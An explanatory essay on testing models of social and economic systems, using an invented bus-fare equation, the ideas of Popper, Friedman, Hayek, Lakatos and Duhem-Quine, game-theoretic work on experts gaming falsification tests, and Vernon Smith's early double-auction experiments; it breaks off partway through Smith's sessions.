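# How well experiments and falsification test models of social and economic systems

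## Models, predictions and tests

A model of a social or economic system is a simplified description of how the system works, usually a set of equations or a computer program, used to calculate what the system does in given circumstances. Finance ministries and central banks consult such models before changing taxes or interest rates, and social scientists build them to explain things like unemployment and segregated neighbourhoods. They are hard to test because nobody can rerun a country's last ten years under a different tax, and because a forecast can be right or wrong for reasons that have little to do with the model.

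The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes models of this kind as representing a selected part or aspect of the world, called the target system. They leave out most of the world, and modellers often deliberately distort what remains, as when economists assume fully rational people or markets in perfect equilibrium. Nearly every model is therefore false as a complete description, as everyone involved knows. A test can show whether the model gets right the particular thing its users want from it.

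### A bus system and its model

Take an invented city whose buses carry 100,000 riders. The transport office has a model that consists of one equation:

riders = 100,000 × (new fare ÷ old fare)^−0.3 × (new fuel price ÷ old fuel price)^0.2

The fare and the fuel price are the model's inputs, and the number of riders is its output. The exponents, −0.3 and 0.2, are its parameters, which the office estimated from past data and holds fixed from one calculation to the next. Economists call exponents like these elasticities. An elasticity of −0.3 means that a 1% rise in the fare reduces the number of riders by roughly 0.3%.

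The city is made up, but the numbers are of a realistic size. According to *Dynamic Estimates of Fare Elasticity for U.S. Public Transit* (2015), a study of 198 American agencies, transit agencies have for decades used −0.3 as a rule of thumb for the fare exponent, and research on European data has found a stronger response, particularly in the long run. In *The Cross Elasticity Between Gasoline Prices and Transit Use*, Nowak and Savage (2013) estimated the fuel exponent for Chicago from twelve years of monthly data, separately for city rail, city buses, commuter rail and suburban buses.

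Now the city raises the fare by 10%. To forecast next year's ridership, the office also needs next year's fuel price, which it doesn't know, so it assumes the price will hold steady. Since 1.1^−0.3 is about 0.972, the forecast is about 97,200 riders. Then fuel falls by 25%, some riders go back to their cars, and the buses carry 92,000. The forecast is too high by 5,200, nearly twice the 2,800 riders the office expected to lose from the fare rise. Anyone who compared the two totals would conclude the model was bad.

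With the true fuel price, the fuel term is 0.75^0.2, or about 0.944, and the equation predicts 100,000 × 0.972 × 0.944, or about 91,750 riders. This is within 250 riders of the count, an error of about 0.25 per cent. Nearly all of the original error came from the assumed fuel price.

A clerk uses a simpler method. Ridership fell by 8% last year, so the clerk assumes it will fall by 8% again and predicts 92,000, which is exactly right. But the clerk's rule doesn't include the fare, so it would have predicted 92,000 even if the city had frozen the fare or doubled it. The office's equation predicts 94,400 for a frozen fare and the same fall in fuel prices. A council can therefore use the equation, but not the clerk's rule, to estimate how many riders the city lost because of the fare rise, though the estimate may be wrong.

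Economists call rules like the clerk's "naive models". Few forecasters would rely on them, but *Prediction and Forecasting, Economic*, an encyclopedia article from the 1960s, recommends them as minimum standards. Used this way, they are benchmark rules, simple methods that a model must beat to show that it adds anything. The article also points out that projections of past movements usually miss turning points, as the clerk's will in the year when the buses stop losing riders.

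### Conditional predictions and event forecasts

The office produced two kinds of statement. "If the fare rises by 10% and fuel falls by 25%, the buses will carry about 91,750 riders" is a conditional prediction, a statement of what a system would do if certain conditions held, whether or not they ever do. "The buses will carry 97,200 riders next year" is an event forecast, a statement that a particular thing will happen, or that a quantity will take a particular value, by a given date.

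Much of economic theory consists of conditional predictions, often without numbers. The law of demand, for example, predicts that people will buy more of a good if its price falls, but not when the price will fall. Even the office's equation doesn't forecast next year by itself, because it doesn't forecast fuel prices. To get an event forecast, the office had to add auxiliary assumptions, which are anything besides the model itself that a prediction needs. These included steady fuel prices, ticket machines that count properly, and no drivers' strike.

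An event forecast can fail for any of these reasons. A conditional prediction guards against some of them by including them in its "if" clause, but seldom all of them. In *Predictions* (2009), the philosopher Daniel Little says the obstacles to social prediction include causes that nobody has yet recognised and "other things equal" clauses that often don't hold. If a new tram line had opened that year, the office's conditional prediction would also have been wrong, unless its condition had mentioned trams.

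Forecasters compare two kinds of forecast to tell bad inputs from a bad model. *Forecasting with regression*, a section of Hyndman and Athanasopoulos's textbook on forecasting, separates ex ante forecasts, which use only what people knew in advance, from ex post forecasts, which use the later, true values of the inputs. The 97,200 is an ex ante forecast and the 91,750 an ex post one, and the gap between them comes from the wrong guess about fuel. The forecaster may look up the inputs afterwards, but may not use the outcome to estimate the model. If the office had adjusted its exponents after seeing the 92,000, a forecast close to 92,000 would not have counted in the model's favour.

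An office that cannot predict fuel prices can also publish several conditional predictions, which the textbook calls scenario forecasts. The equation gives about 91,750 riders if fuel falls by 25% and about 101,600 if it rises by 25%, a gain in riders despite the higher fare. Error bands around such figures cover only the uncertainty in the model, since each scenario treats its fuel price as known.

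Sources use the terms "conditional" and "unconditional" differently, which can mislead readers. *Least Squares Prediction*, a set of econometrics notes, calls a forecast "unconditional" when the inputs are known and "conditional" when they must be forecast first. By that definition, 97,200 is the conditional forecast.

### What "unobserved" can mean

A prediction must concern an outcome that the predictor has not seen, but the outcome need not be in the future. The 1960s encyclopedia article defines a forecast as a statement about an unknown and uncertain event, and allows that the event could in principle be in the past or present. Suppose the office finds the 1995 fares and fuel prices in its archive, along with a ridership ledger that nobody has opened. The equation's ridership figure for 1995 is then a prediction that the ledger can refute, provided that whoever estimated the exponents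 never saw the ledger.

The unobserved case may also be somewhere else. If a neighbouring city with 40,000 riders plans the same 10% rise, the equation predicts about 38,900 riders at steady fuel prices, assuming its people respond as the first city's people do. Or the case may be a rule that no one has tried. Heckman (2010), in *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, similarly separates three questions in policy analysis: what a programme did where it ran, what the same programme would do in another environment, and what a policy that nobody has experienced would do. Heckman calls the last problem the most ambitious, and adds that economic policy analysts have to solve it daily.

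The bus equation shows why it is hard. If the council asks how many people would ride free buses, the equation predicts infinitely many, because raising a fare of zero to the power −0.3 means dividing by zero. This happens even if the equation has fitted every fare rise on record.

Another sort of unobserved outcome can't be found in an archive or learned by waiting. The equation implies that the city would have had 94,400 riders this year if it had left the fare alone, but the city changed the fare, so nobody can check that figure by counting riders.

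### Structural models and treatment effects

To predict the effect of free buses, the office would need a structural model, which describes how people decide and interact and so can make predictions about rules not yet tried. A simple version might have each commuter compare the cost of the bus (the fare plus an amount for travel time) with the cost of driving (fuel and parking) and choose the cheaper. Predicted ridership can then never exceed the number of commuters, and the model still works when the fare is zero.

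An economist can also use a model like this to predict the effect of one policy from the effects of another. If commuters care only about the difference between the two costs, a new parking charge of one dollar sends as many people to the buses as a fare cut of one dollar would. The office could therefore use its record of past fare changes to predict the effect of a parking charge in a city where parking has always been free. Heckman gives a real example of the same reasoning, from Cameron and Taber's work on college enrolment. In the model, people enrol if the expected gain in earnings exceeds the cost. An economist who has seen how enrolment responds to a change in tuition fees can then predict how it would respond to an equal and opposite change in the expected gain, even if that gain has never varied. This prediction assumes that people treat a dollar of cost and a dollar of gain alike.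 The corresponding assumption about buses would be false if drivers resented parking charges more than fares.

Heckman notes that a relationship was originally called structural if it stayed the same under a certain class of policy changes. By that standard, the office's one-line equation may well be structural for modest fare changes, as long as the −0.3 stays fixed, but it is plainly not structural for free buses. Heckman also revives the economist Jacob Marschak's point that many policy questions can be answered with only some combination of parameters that stays fixed, without the whole model. For example, a council voting on a 10% fare rise needs the −0.3 but not a theory of commuters.

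Much policy research avoids theories of behaviour and estimates the effect of one past programme. It usually estimates the treatment effect, the average difference that a programme makes to the outcomes of those who receive it. Todd and Wolpin (2023), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, describe a long rivalry between economists who work this way and those who build structural models of behaviour. Estimating a treatment effect requires few assumptions, but the result typically reveals little about other programme designs. Structural models can cover many designs, but they require extra assumptions about the form of the equations, and their builders may disagree about how people make decisions.

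### Controlled experiments

A person's treatment effect is the difference between two outcomes, Y₁ with the programme and Y₀ without it. Nobody can observe both for the same person at the same time, so a controlled experiment compares groups. Suppose the bus operator draws 20,000 card-holders and picks 10,000 of them by lot to pay the higher fare (the treatment group), while the other 10,000 keep paying the old one (the control group). Because of this random assignment, the control group's average Y₀ is a fair estimate of the average Y₀ that the treatment group would have had. The difference between the two groups' average outcomes is therefore an estimate of the average treatment effect, with a chance error that shrinks as the groups grow. If the operator had let people volunteer for the higher fare, the groups might have differed in income or distance from work, and the comparison would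 have mixed those differences with the effect of the fare.

The experiment also reduces the fuel problem, because fuel prices affect both groups alike and so barely change the predicted effect of the fare. For every 100 trips each group made last year, the office's equation predicts 94.4 this year for the control group and 91.7 for the treatment group, a difference of 2.7. With steady fuel prices, it would have predicted 100 and 97.2, a difference of 2.8.

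The close match at 91,750 was weaker evidence than it looked. A rival equation in which the fare has no effect and the fuel exponent is 0.29 instead of 0.2 gives 92,000 riders for the same year, a slightly better fit. One year's total cannot distinguish the two equations, because the fare and the fuel price moved together and either could account for part of the fall. The lottery can distinguish them, because the rival equation predicts no difference between the groups and the office's equation predicts a difference of 2.7 trips per hundred. Todd and Wolpin argue that when a model fails to forecast one group's outcomes in a randomized experiment, the fault lies with the model, because random assignment has made the groups alike in everything the researcher could not measure.

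### Falsification

All of this rests on falsification, the idea that a failed prediction counts against the theory that implied it, which the philosopher Karl Popper made famous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he started from an asymmetry, in that no number of agreeing observations can prove a universal claim, but one genuine counterexample refutes it. People can also find some evidence for almost any theory, so Popper gave credit only for surviving a risky prediction, one that could well have turned out false. The prediction that ridership will change next year carries almost no risk. A much riskier prediction is that card-holders who pay 10% more will make between 2% and 3.5% fewer trips than those who do not. Popper also wanted scientists to agree before the test on which observations would count as a refutation, so the operator should write that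 range down before the lottery.

Popper knew that testing a theory is messier in practice than in logic. An apparent counterexample may be a measurement error, and a model yields a prediction only when combined with auxiliary assumptions. If the model and the assumptions together imply 97,200 riders and 92,000 turn up, at least one of them is false, but logic alone does not identify which. Philosophers have argued at length about how far theories of society can still be falsified given this problem. The transport office could check easily because only the fuel price assumption was in doubt and the true price was on public record. A model of a national economy may depend on hundreds of assumptions, many of which nobody can check afterwards.

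In the invented city, the method with the perfect forecast contained nothing about fares. The equation that missed by 5,200 riders may have had the fare effect about right. Of the three equations and guesses that used the fare or fuel price, the one that came closest to the year's total included no fare effect. Which kind of success or failure is evidence about the model?

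## Arguments over what can refute a model of society

The clerk's rule got the year's ridership exactly right but did not mention fares. Karl Popper, the economists Milton Friedman and Friedrich Hayek, and the engineer Jay Forrester would probably all have given the clerk little credit, because they held, in different ways, that people should judge a theory of society by its conditional predictions. They disagreed about how much such a prediction can specify, and above all about whether it can include numbers.

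### Prophecy and conditional prediction

Popper argued against historicism, the belief that history moves by fixed laws towards a definite end. Much of historicism's appeal came from the idea that if astronomy can predict eclipses, a science of society should be able to predict revolutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper replied that eclipses are a misleading example. Most predictions in natural science are conditional, and astronomers can derive long-range forecasts of events from them only because the solar system is nearly isolated, changes little and repeats itself. Popper thought such systems were rare in nature and was sure that modern society is not one.

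Popper also accused historicists of mistaking trends for laws. A trend is a fact about one stretch of history, and it can reverse when the conditions behind it change. The clerk's 8% annual fall is such a trend. Popper added that we can't predict the parts of history that depend on future scientific discoveries, because we can't know those discoveries in advance.

These arguments work well against long-range prophecy about whole societies. They are weaker against forecasts of events in general, because a system can be more or less isolated and stable. A statistician who counts a country's ten-year-olds can predict fairly accurately how many thirty-year-olds it will have in twenty years, barring war or mass migration. The philosopher Richard Hudelson objected that Popper never showed that laws of social development are impossible, and that Marx did not confuse trends with laws.

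In *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, Friedman (1966) wanted economists to build generalisations that predict the consequences of any change in circumstances, and to judge them only by how well the predictions fit experience. The predictions could concern past events whose records had not yet been checked. Friedman's example was a hypothesis about 1906 that a search of the records could contradict.

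An economist predicting what an unread record for 1906 contains works forward from known circumstances to a result, just as one would for next year. Running a model backwards is different, because the modeller starts from the present state and infers the past that produced it. Symons and Boschetti (2012) argue in *How Computational Models Predict the Behavior of Complex Systems* that such inferences deserve less trust than the model's predictions, since many pasts can lead to the same present. In the bus equation, for example, a count of 91,750 riders fits a 10% fare rise with a 25% fall in fuel prices as well as it fits a 33% fare rise with steady fuel prices. People who admit that their model forecasts badly often say that it is still good for explaining the past, and this ambiguity is a reason to doubt them.

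Friedman's essay is best known for the claim that unrealistic assumptions don't count against a theory whose predictions hold up. Cigarette makers, with their brands and advertising, are very different from the many identical sellers in the textbook model of a competitive market, but Friedman still expected that model to predict roughly how a higher cigarette tax would affect shop prices. The same model would have given the wrong prediction for the price controls of the Second World War. Costs must have risen while the legal price stayed fixed, so the model predicts that firms would have cut production. Instead, the cigarette firms kept reasonably well to the legal price and produced substantially more, presumably to protect their brands and market shares.

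The example is awkward for Friedman because, if the competitive model works for taxes and fails for price controls, its users need to know beforehand which kind of question they have. Friedman wrote that people would "doubtless" have recognised the problem before the event, but he was writing after it, and near the end of the essay he called for research into how to choose a model for a given problem. Without rules for that choice, a defender of any model can explain away any failure by saying the model was never meant for that question.

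### Whether numbers are within reach

Friedman thought a theory was more fruitful the more precise its predictions were. Hayek thought such precision was mostly out of reach in economics and that pursuing it had done harm. His Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (Hayek, 1974), gives the example of a ball game between a few players of about equal skill. Someone who knew the state of each player's attention, perceptions, heart, lungs and muscles at every moment could probably predict the result. Nobody can know all this, so the result cannot be predicted scientifically. But a spectator who knows the rules of various games will soon recognise which one is being played and what kinds of action to expect. Hayek called these pattern predictions. They describe the general form of an outcome, such as its direction or shape, but not individual values.

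Hayek thought that economists are in the spectator's position. Prices depend on what each buyer and seller knows about their own circumstances, and no observer can collect all of that. Statistics about the participants aren't enough, because prices also depend on how particular people and firms are connected. Hayek valued equations that link all prices and quantities because they describe the pattern. But he agreed with Vilfredo Pareto, a founder of this kind of mathematics, that it would be absurd to expect anyone to fill in all the numbers.

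Hayek's main case was unemployment. The theory behind the policy of the time linked total employment to total spending, and Hayek admitted that strong statistical evidence supported it, but he thought it was false. He thought the main cause of unemployment was a mismatch between the goods people wanted and the industries where labour and capital had gone, and that distorted wages and prices kept this mismatch in place. Nobody can measure the mismatch, because nobody knows what the undistorted wages would be. Hayek still claimed that experience could prove his theory false, for instance if a general rise in wages, with a constant money supply, did not lead to unemployment.

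Forrester reached a similar position through computer simulation. He founded system dynamics, a method of simulating stocks, flows and the feedback between them, such as a warehouse whose manager orders more as the shelves empty. Lane (2012), in *What Is A 'Policy Insight'?*, quotes a passage in Forrester's *Industrial Dynamics* (1961) that warns against using the method to forecast "specific future events". The method was meant to give managers a better feel for what makes their system succeed. Its classic results concern supply chains. Stocks overshoot and then undershoot when managers pay too little attention to goods they have ordered but not yet received, and a firm's orders swing more widely when it hurries to restore its stocks. These results describe the shape of behaviour over time, although the simulation behind them produces exact figures.

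Lane, who works in system dynamics, says that clients are often dissatisfied with qualitative insights and want to know the consequences of a policy in detail, but then distrust the detail. *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a system dynamics study of what happens when population and industry keep growing on a finite planet, suffered most from such expectations. Lane insists that it made no forecasts, but by the late 1980s people remembered it as having predicted some kind of catastrophe. Hayek might have been expected to sympathise with a pattern prediction, but he used his Nobel lecture to complain about the publicity the study had received in the name of science. Some system dynamicists do treat forecasting as a legitimate aim, and Lane grants that they have a coherent case.

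Popper's position on numbers is harder to classify. He cared about how much a theory rules out, and a theory can rule out a great deal without numbers. In *Science*, a lecture about his own work, Popper (1957) says that lack of exactness was never what bothered him about Marxism and psychoanalysis.

If Hayek was right, the transport office may predict that a fare rise will lose riders, but it should treat the exponent of −0.3 as a local and temporary fact. Some evidence supports this, since researchers have found a stronger response in Europe than the American rule of thumb suggests. But Hayek concluded more than his argument supports. He showed that nobody can calculate every price in an economy from the circumstances of every person in it. Predicting the average response of thousands of passengers to a fare is a much smaller task, and that average may stay steady enough to give a useful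 number even if nobody can say why a particular passenger stayed at home. Only tests can settle whether it does. Robert Lucas later gave economists a specific reason for doubt when he argued that such numbers may shift when the policy changes.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Write T for the theory, A for the auxiliary assumptions and C for the conditions in the "if" clause. Together they imply an outcome O:

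(T and A and C) → O

If O doesn't happen, all that follows is

not T, or not A, or not C

and more than one of them may be false. Suppose the fare rises by 10%, fuel falls by 25%, the equation gives 91,750 riders, and only 85,000 turn up. The council can look up the fare and the fuel price, so C is safe. That leaves the equation and assumptions such as working ticket machines and no new tram line. The physicist Pierre Duhem made this point in 1906 and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made a more sweeping version of it in 1951, so philosophers call it the Duhem-Quine problem. It means that a determined defender can save any theory from any result.

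The discovery of Neptune, one of Popper's favourite examples of a decisive test, illustrates the problem. In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory implied. Adams and Leverrier, working independently, kept the theory, assumed that an unseen planet was responsible, and calculated where it had to be. Galle looked there and found Neptune. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher whom Popper had taught, asked what astronomers would have done if Galle had seen nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answered that they would have kept Newton's theory and blamed the earth's atmosphere, or an asteroid belt that hid the planet. Lakatos called the auxiliary hypotheses around a major theory its "protective belt".

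Popper held that saving a theory with an assumption made up for the purpose, or by reinterpreting the theory after the fact, lowers its scientific status. He accused the followers of Marx of doing this. Their early predictions about the coming revolution were testable and failed, and they then reinterpreted both the theory and the evidence to make them agree. But astronomers also introduced Neptune as an assumption to save Newton's theory. Popper later accepted that scientists routinely and properly adjust their auxiliary assumptions, and objected only to changes whose sole purpose was to escape refutation.

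Lakatos instead judged a whole series of changes together. In a progressive research programme, the changes to the protective belt lead to new predictions, and some of these come true. In a degenerating one, each change only explains the latest failure after the fact. If the transport office blames a new tram line for the missing 6,750 riders, it implies that the losses are on routes near the tram and that ridership elsewhere matches the equation. An analyst can check both. If the office blames a sour public mood, it makes no further claim to check. But a degenerating programme can always recover, and Lakatos set no deadline for it, so a council can't use his test to decide when to give up on an equation.

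Suppose the council is 90% sure of the equation and 60% sure of the auxiliary assumptions, treats the two as independent, and thinks the failure equally likely whenever at least one is wrong. Before the test, the chance that both are right is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. The failure rules out that case, leaving 0.46. The chance that the equation is right and the assumptions are wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. So the council should now be 0.36 ÷ 0.46, or 78%, sure of the equation, and only 13% sure of the assumptions.

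If the council had inspected the ticket machines and checked for new tram lines beforehand, and so had been 99% sure of the assumptions, the same failure would have cut its confidence in the equation from 90% to about 8%. The logic is the same in both cases, but the second test is much better because the council checked what it could before seeing the result.

Economists usually find themselves in the first situation, and John Stuart Mill gave them a philosophy for it in the 1830s and 1840s. Mill compared the study of society to the study of tides. Scientists understand the pull of the sun and moon, but the wind and the shape of the coast make predictions for any particular harbour inexact. Mill thought economists know their main causes, such as the desire for wealth, from ordinary experience. Their laws are inexact, meaning they hold only when disturbing causes are absent. In his view, an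 economist whose prediction fails should look for a disturbing cause that the calculation left out.

This could excuse anything, so Daniel Hausman, in *The Inexact and Separate Science of Economics* (1992), set conditions on it. An inexact law should be reliable once economists allow for known interferences, and more reliable as they add qualifications. When it fails, they should usually be able to say what interfered. Hausman also proposed that people blame a failed prediction on its most uncertain premise, as in the 90% and 60% example. In economics that premise is very often an auxiliary assumption. This policy is reasonable each time, but economists who follow it for decades with poor data will learn little about their basic theory.

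### Conditions that never hold exactly

Hayek's test of his unemployment theory requires a general rise in wages with a constant money supply. Money supplies are rarely constant, so a defender can nearly always say that the conditions were not met. Critics of computer models argue more generally that the models only predict what will happen under stated conditions, which never hold exactly, so nobody can test the predictions.

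Symons and Boschetti answer that every science except the most general physics makes conditional predictions, so the objection would apply to far more than computer models. They also think the critics expect the wrong thing from a prediction. In *Why the outputs of models should be interpreted as predictions*, they describe a prediction as an estimate of the range of possible states. Weather forecasts are unreliable beyond five or six days, but travellers know they won't need a heavy winter coat in Darwin in summer. Geophysicists can't say when a large earthquake will come, but they know roughly which regions need expensive earthquake-proof buildings. On this view, a model is useful if it rules out futures that a planner would otherwise have to prepare for, and the question is whether it does this better than other methods, including expert judgement.

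The first of these answers is not very reassuring by itself, since other sciences might have the same problem. A better reason to think that most conditional predictions are testable is that a small departure from the condition usually makes a small difference, and the model often gives its size. If the council planned a fare rise of 10% and rounding made it 9.6%, the equation's prediction changes by only about 100 riders in 97,000. The office's guess about fuel prices was much further out, but the office could put in the true price. The serious problems come from departures for which the model has no variable, like the tram, and from conditions far from anything on record, like free buses.

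Hayek's theory is harder to test here than the bus equation. An economist who knew how far a given growth in the money supply offsets a given rise in wages could correct for the growth and still run the test. A theory without numbers can't supply that correction. Giving up numbers therefore removes some ways of testing a theory under imperfect conditions, which Hayek doesn't seem to have considered.

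Boschetti and Symons also criticise modellers who say their models are for learning or communication, not prediction. A trainee pilot learns from a flight simulator only as far as it behaves like the real plane. This seems right, and it also applies to Forrester's managers. If a simulation teaches them to keep track of outstanding orders, it implies that managers who do so will have steadier stocks, and researchers can check whether they do. Forrester and Peter Senge later drew up a list of tests for such models.

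### How much a prediction rules out

In 1919, Popper told the psychologist Alfred Adler about a child whose case didn't seem to fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler easily explained the case with his theory, though he had not seen the child, and cited his "thousandfold experience". Popper suggested that Adler would now count this case as further support. In the same year, astronomers photographed stars near the sun during an eclipse to check Einstein's prediction that the sun's gravity bends starlight. The photographs might have shown no bending, which is what everybody would have expected before Einstein. Popper concluded that a theory is better the more possible observations it rules out.

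Probability theory can measure the difference. Take a theory T, a rival R and a successful prediction S. By Bayes's theorem,

new odds of T against R = old odds × P(S given T) ÷ P(S given R)

P(S given T) can't be more than 1, so a success S multiplies the odds of a theory T over its rival R by at most 1 ÷ P(S given R). The more likely the success was according to the rival, the less the theory can gain from it.

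If a theory predicts only that ridership will fall, and a vague rival gives a fall a 50% chance, one correct prediction multiplies the odds in the theory's favour by at most 2, and five independent ones by at most 2⁵ = 32. If the theory instead predicts a fall of between 2% and 3.5%, and the rival gives that range a 5% chance, one correct prediction can multiply the odds by up to 20. For a council that starts with odds of 10 to 1 against the theory, five correct directions bring the odds to at most 3.2 to 1 in favour, and one correct narrow range brings them to at most 2 to 1. Two independent narrow ranges can multiply the odds by up to 400, and it takes at least nine correct directions to exceed that.

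In practice the gains are usually smaller. If the theory itself gives the narrow range only a 70% chance, the factor of 20 becomes 14. Five annual falls in one city's ridership are hardly independent, and the clerk's rule would have predicted all of them. The gain also depends on which rival the theory is compared with. Nearly everyone who thinks about buses expects higher fares to reduce ridership, and against a rival that gives the fall a 95% chance, predicting it correctly multiplies the theory's odds by only about 1.05.

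A failed prediction can count for more than a successful one. If a theory gives the predicted direction a 95% chance and its rival gives it 50%, a success multiplies the odds in favor of the theory by 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or 1.9, while a failure multiplies them by 0.05 ÷ 0.5, or 0.1. One failure therefore more than cancels three successes. This is a milder version of Popper's asymmetry between confirming and refuting, and it holds even when theories predict only probabilities.

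Hayek insisted that pattern predictions are falsifiable, and Scheall's *Lesser Degrees of Explanation* tries to work out what that means. Scheall grades predictions from 0, for a statement that rules out nothing, to 1, for one that rules out every outcome but one. A pattern prediction falls in between, so at least one possible observation would contradict it, which is a low bar. Scheall also separates two kinds of ignorance that lower the grade. With a data problem, which is the situation Hayek usually described, economists know the equations but not the values to put in them. With a theory problem, the equations lack some of the variables that matter. Scheall finds this second problem implicit in Hayek's remark that even all our scientific knowledge supplies only a small part of what we need to judge a real event. If so, a failed pattern prediction doesn't necessarily refute the theory behind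 it.

Some predicted patterns rule out many outcomes, though. Suppose a model of a supply chain with a shop, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory predicts that orders swing more widely at each step away from the shop. The four stages can be ranked in 24 ways, so a rival model that treats every ranking as equally likely gives the predicted one a chance of about 4%. A success can therefore multiply the odds in the model's favor by up to 24. That is more than the narrow range for ridership can provide, even though the prediction contains no numbers. Hayek's prediction about wages gives only a direction, so a success can multiply the odds by at most 2 against a rival that would get it right half the time.

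### Theories made to pass the test

These calculations assume that the theorist is sincere. In *Falsifiability*, Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) study a theorist who may know nothing and only want the fee. In their model, a tester, Alice, hires an expert, Bob. She follows Popper and pays only for a theory that rules out some outcome, and she fines Bob if that outcome occurs.

In the simplest case, somebody will draw one ball from an urn, and the ball may be any of 20 colours. Bob receives a fee worth 1 to him for naming a colour that he says cannot come up, and a fine that costs him 15 if it does. If he has never seen the urn, he can pick a colour at random. Whatever the urn contains, the ball has a 1 in 20 chance of matching his pick, so on average he gains 1 − 15/20 = 0.25. Alice could deter him by raising the fine above 20. But if the urn holds equal numbers of every colour, that fine would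 also deter an expert who had looked inside, because every colour has a 1 in 20 chance of being drawn.

More data don't help Alice. Suppose the data are a series of heads and tails, and she demands a theory that, at every point, rules out some future sequence. Bob picks a random sequence of 10 results and predicts that the first 10 tosses will not produce it. He does the same for the next 11 tosses, then the next 12, and so on for ever. His theory makes infinitely many predictions, and a single failure would refute it. But the first has a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing, the second 1 in 2,048, and the chance that any of them ever fails is at most 1 in 512, whatever the data. If he starts with longer sequences, he can make the risk as small as he likes. Olszewski and Sandroni prove that for any fee and any fine, some random choice of this kind leaves Bob better off than refusing, even if he always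 assumes the worst possible data.

Alice could instead pay Bob when the data agree with his theory. Under some technical conditions, an ignorant expert will accept any such contract that an informed expert would accept. If learning the truth costs Bob anything, he will prefer to make up a theory at random.

One kind of contract does keep the ignorant Bob away. Suppose Alice watches swans one at a time, and Bob's theory gives the probability that each will be white. She uses the theory to calculate a number m such that, if the theory is true, there is at most a 1% chance that the first non-white swan comes after m or more white ones. She pays Bob 0.1 in advance and fines him 1 if that happens. An expert who knows the true probabilities expects to lose at most 0.01 in fines, so he accepts. An ignorant Bob can pick his theory at random, but some run of white swans is always long enough to get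 him fined for nearly any theory he might have picked. If he assumes the worst, he refuses. Unlike Popper's strict falsification, this contract can penalise a true theory through bad luck. Its inventors also admit that an ignorant expert fails only if the swans arrive in that pattern. An earlier paper of theirs gives a more complicated test that he fails on a much larger set of outcomes.

Olszewski and Sandroni accept that falsifiability is a useful criterion when the expert is honest. Their Alice is in an unusually weak position because she has no opinion about which theories are likely and no rival theory to compare with Bob's. If she had a rival, she could track how the evidence changed the odds between the two theories. A rival that treats every sequence of heads and tails as equally likely gives Bob's first prohibition a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of holding, so its success multiplies the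 odds in Bob's favour by at most 1,024/1,023. If all of his infinitely many prohibitions hold, they multiply the odds by about 1.002 in total.

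## Laboratory experiments

Laboratory economists can settle many more of their auxiliary assumptions before a test than a transport office can. They set the rules of a small market and decide who knows what, so when a prediction fails, there are few possible explanations other than a flaw in the theory.

### Induced values

According to the theory of supply and demand, the price in a competitive market settles where buyers want to buy as many units as sellers want to sell. This is very hard to check in an ordinary market, because nobody can see the most that each buyer would have paid or the least that each seller would have accepted. If coffee sells for four dollars, an economist can always draw supply and demand curves that cross at four dollars, so the price alone doesn't test the theory.

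The economist Vernon Smith got round this by assigning the valuations. Each buyer gets a card with a number on it, such as $2.50, and the experimenter pays the buyer the difference between that number and the price the buyer agrees for one unit of an imaginary good. A buyer with that card who buys at $1.70 earns 80 cents. Each seller's card gives a cost, and the seller earns the price minus the cost. The experimenter therefore knows the valuation of anyone who prefers more money to less, whatever they think of the good. Economists call these valuations induced values. The experimenter can use the cards to calculate the price the theory predicts before anybody trades.

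*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) describes the early sessions, in which most subjects were students who received no money and agreed to think of the difference between the price on their card and the trading price as profit. In one session, the buyers' cards ran from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of 25 cents, and so did the sellers'. At $2.50, four buyers would want to buy and eight sellers would want to sell. At $2.00, six buyers and six sellers would want to trade, so the theory predicts six trades at that price.

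The cards do not force that outcome. They allow any price from $0.75 to $3.25, and all eleven pairs could trade if each buyer dealt with the seller who held the same number, though nobody would then earn anything. No trader knew anyone else's number. They traded by double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out offers, and anyone may accept. A buyer with the $2.50 card might bid $1.00, and a seller with the $1.50 card might ask for $3.60. Once two people agreed, they dropped out until the next period.

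The first trade was at $1.70 and the next at $1.80. After five trades, bidding stopped and Smith closed the market, then reopened it with the same cards, as if on a new day.

| Period | Trades | Average price | Spread around $2.00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $1.80 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 5 | $1.86 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 5 | $2.02 | 5.2% |
| 4 | 7 | $2.03 | 5.5% |
| 5 | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% |

In the fourth period, a buyer and a seller traded who, according to the theory, should not have. By the fifth, the traders made the predicted six trades, at an average of three cents above the predicted price. Under a rival theory in which every price the cards allow is equally likely, the final average would have only a 4% chance of falling within five cents of $2.00, so this one result can multiply the odds in favour of supply and demand by up to 25.

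The theory does not predict how long prices take to reach equilibrium. In another session the predicted price was $10.75, and prices over four periods averaged $5.29, $7.17, $9.06 and $10.90. As a forecast for the first period, the theory would have been off by about half. In a third session Smith handed out new buyers' cards partway through, which raised the predicted price from about $3.13 to $3.45. The average price overshot to $3.68, then fell to $3.52.

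Smith also compared two explanations of how prices move. The older one, named after Léon Walras, is that the price falls faster the more sellers outnumber buyers. With the cards above, sellers outnumber buyers by four at $2.50 and by eight at $3.00, so if speed is proportional to the surplus, the price should fall twice as fast from $3.00 as from $2.50. Smith proposed that the speed depends instead on the profits that traders hope for but cannot all get. The profits they hope for exceed the total available at $2.00 by $1 when the price is $2.50 and by $4 when it is $3.00, so the price should fall four times as fast from $3.00 as from $2.50. Both explanations predict a final price of $2.00, so Smith had to use the sequence of trades to tell them apart. He found that the evidence sharply favoured his own proposal, but he called all the conclusions tentative.

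### A failure that the cards caused

One of these sessions seemed to refute the theory. Every seller had the same cost, $3.10, which was also the predicted price. The average price began at $3.53, settled at $3.32, and barely moved when Smith cut demand. He wondered whether the equilibrium depended on the shape of the supply and demand curves as well as on where they cross. He also suspected that students with no money at stake saw little point in selling at zero profit.

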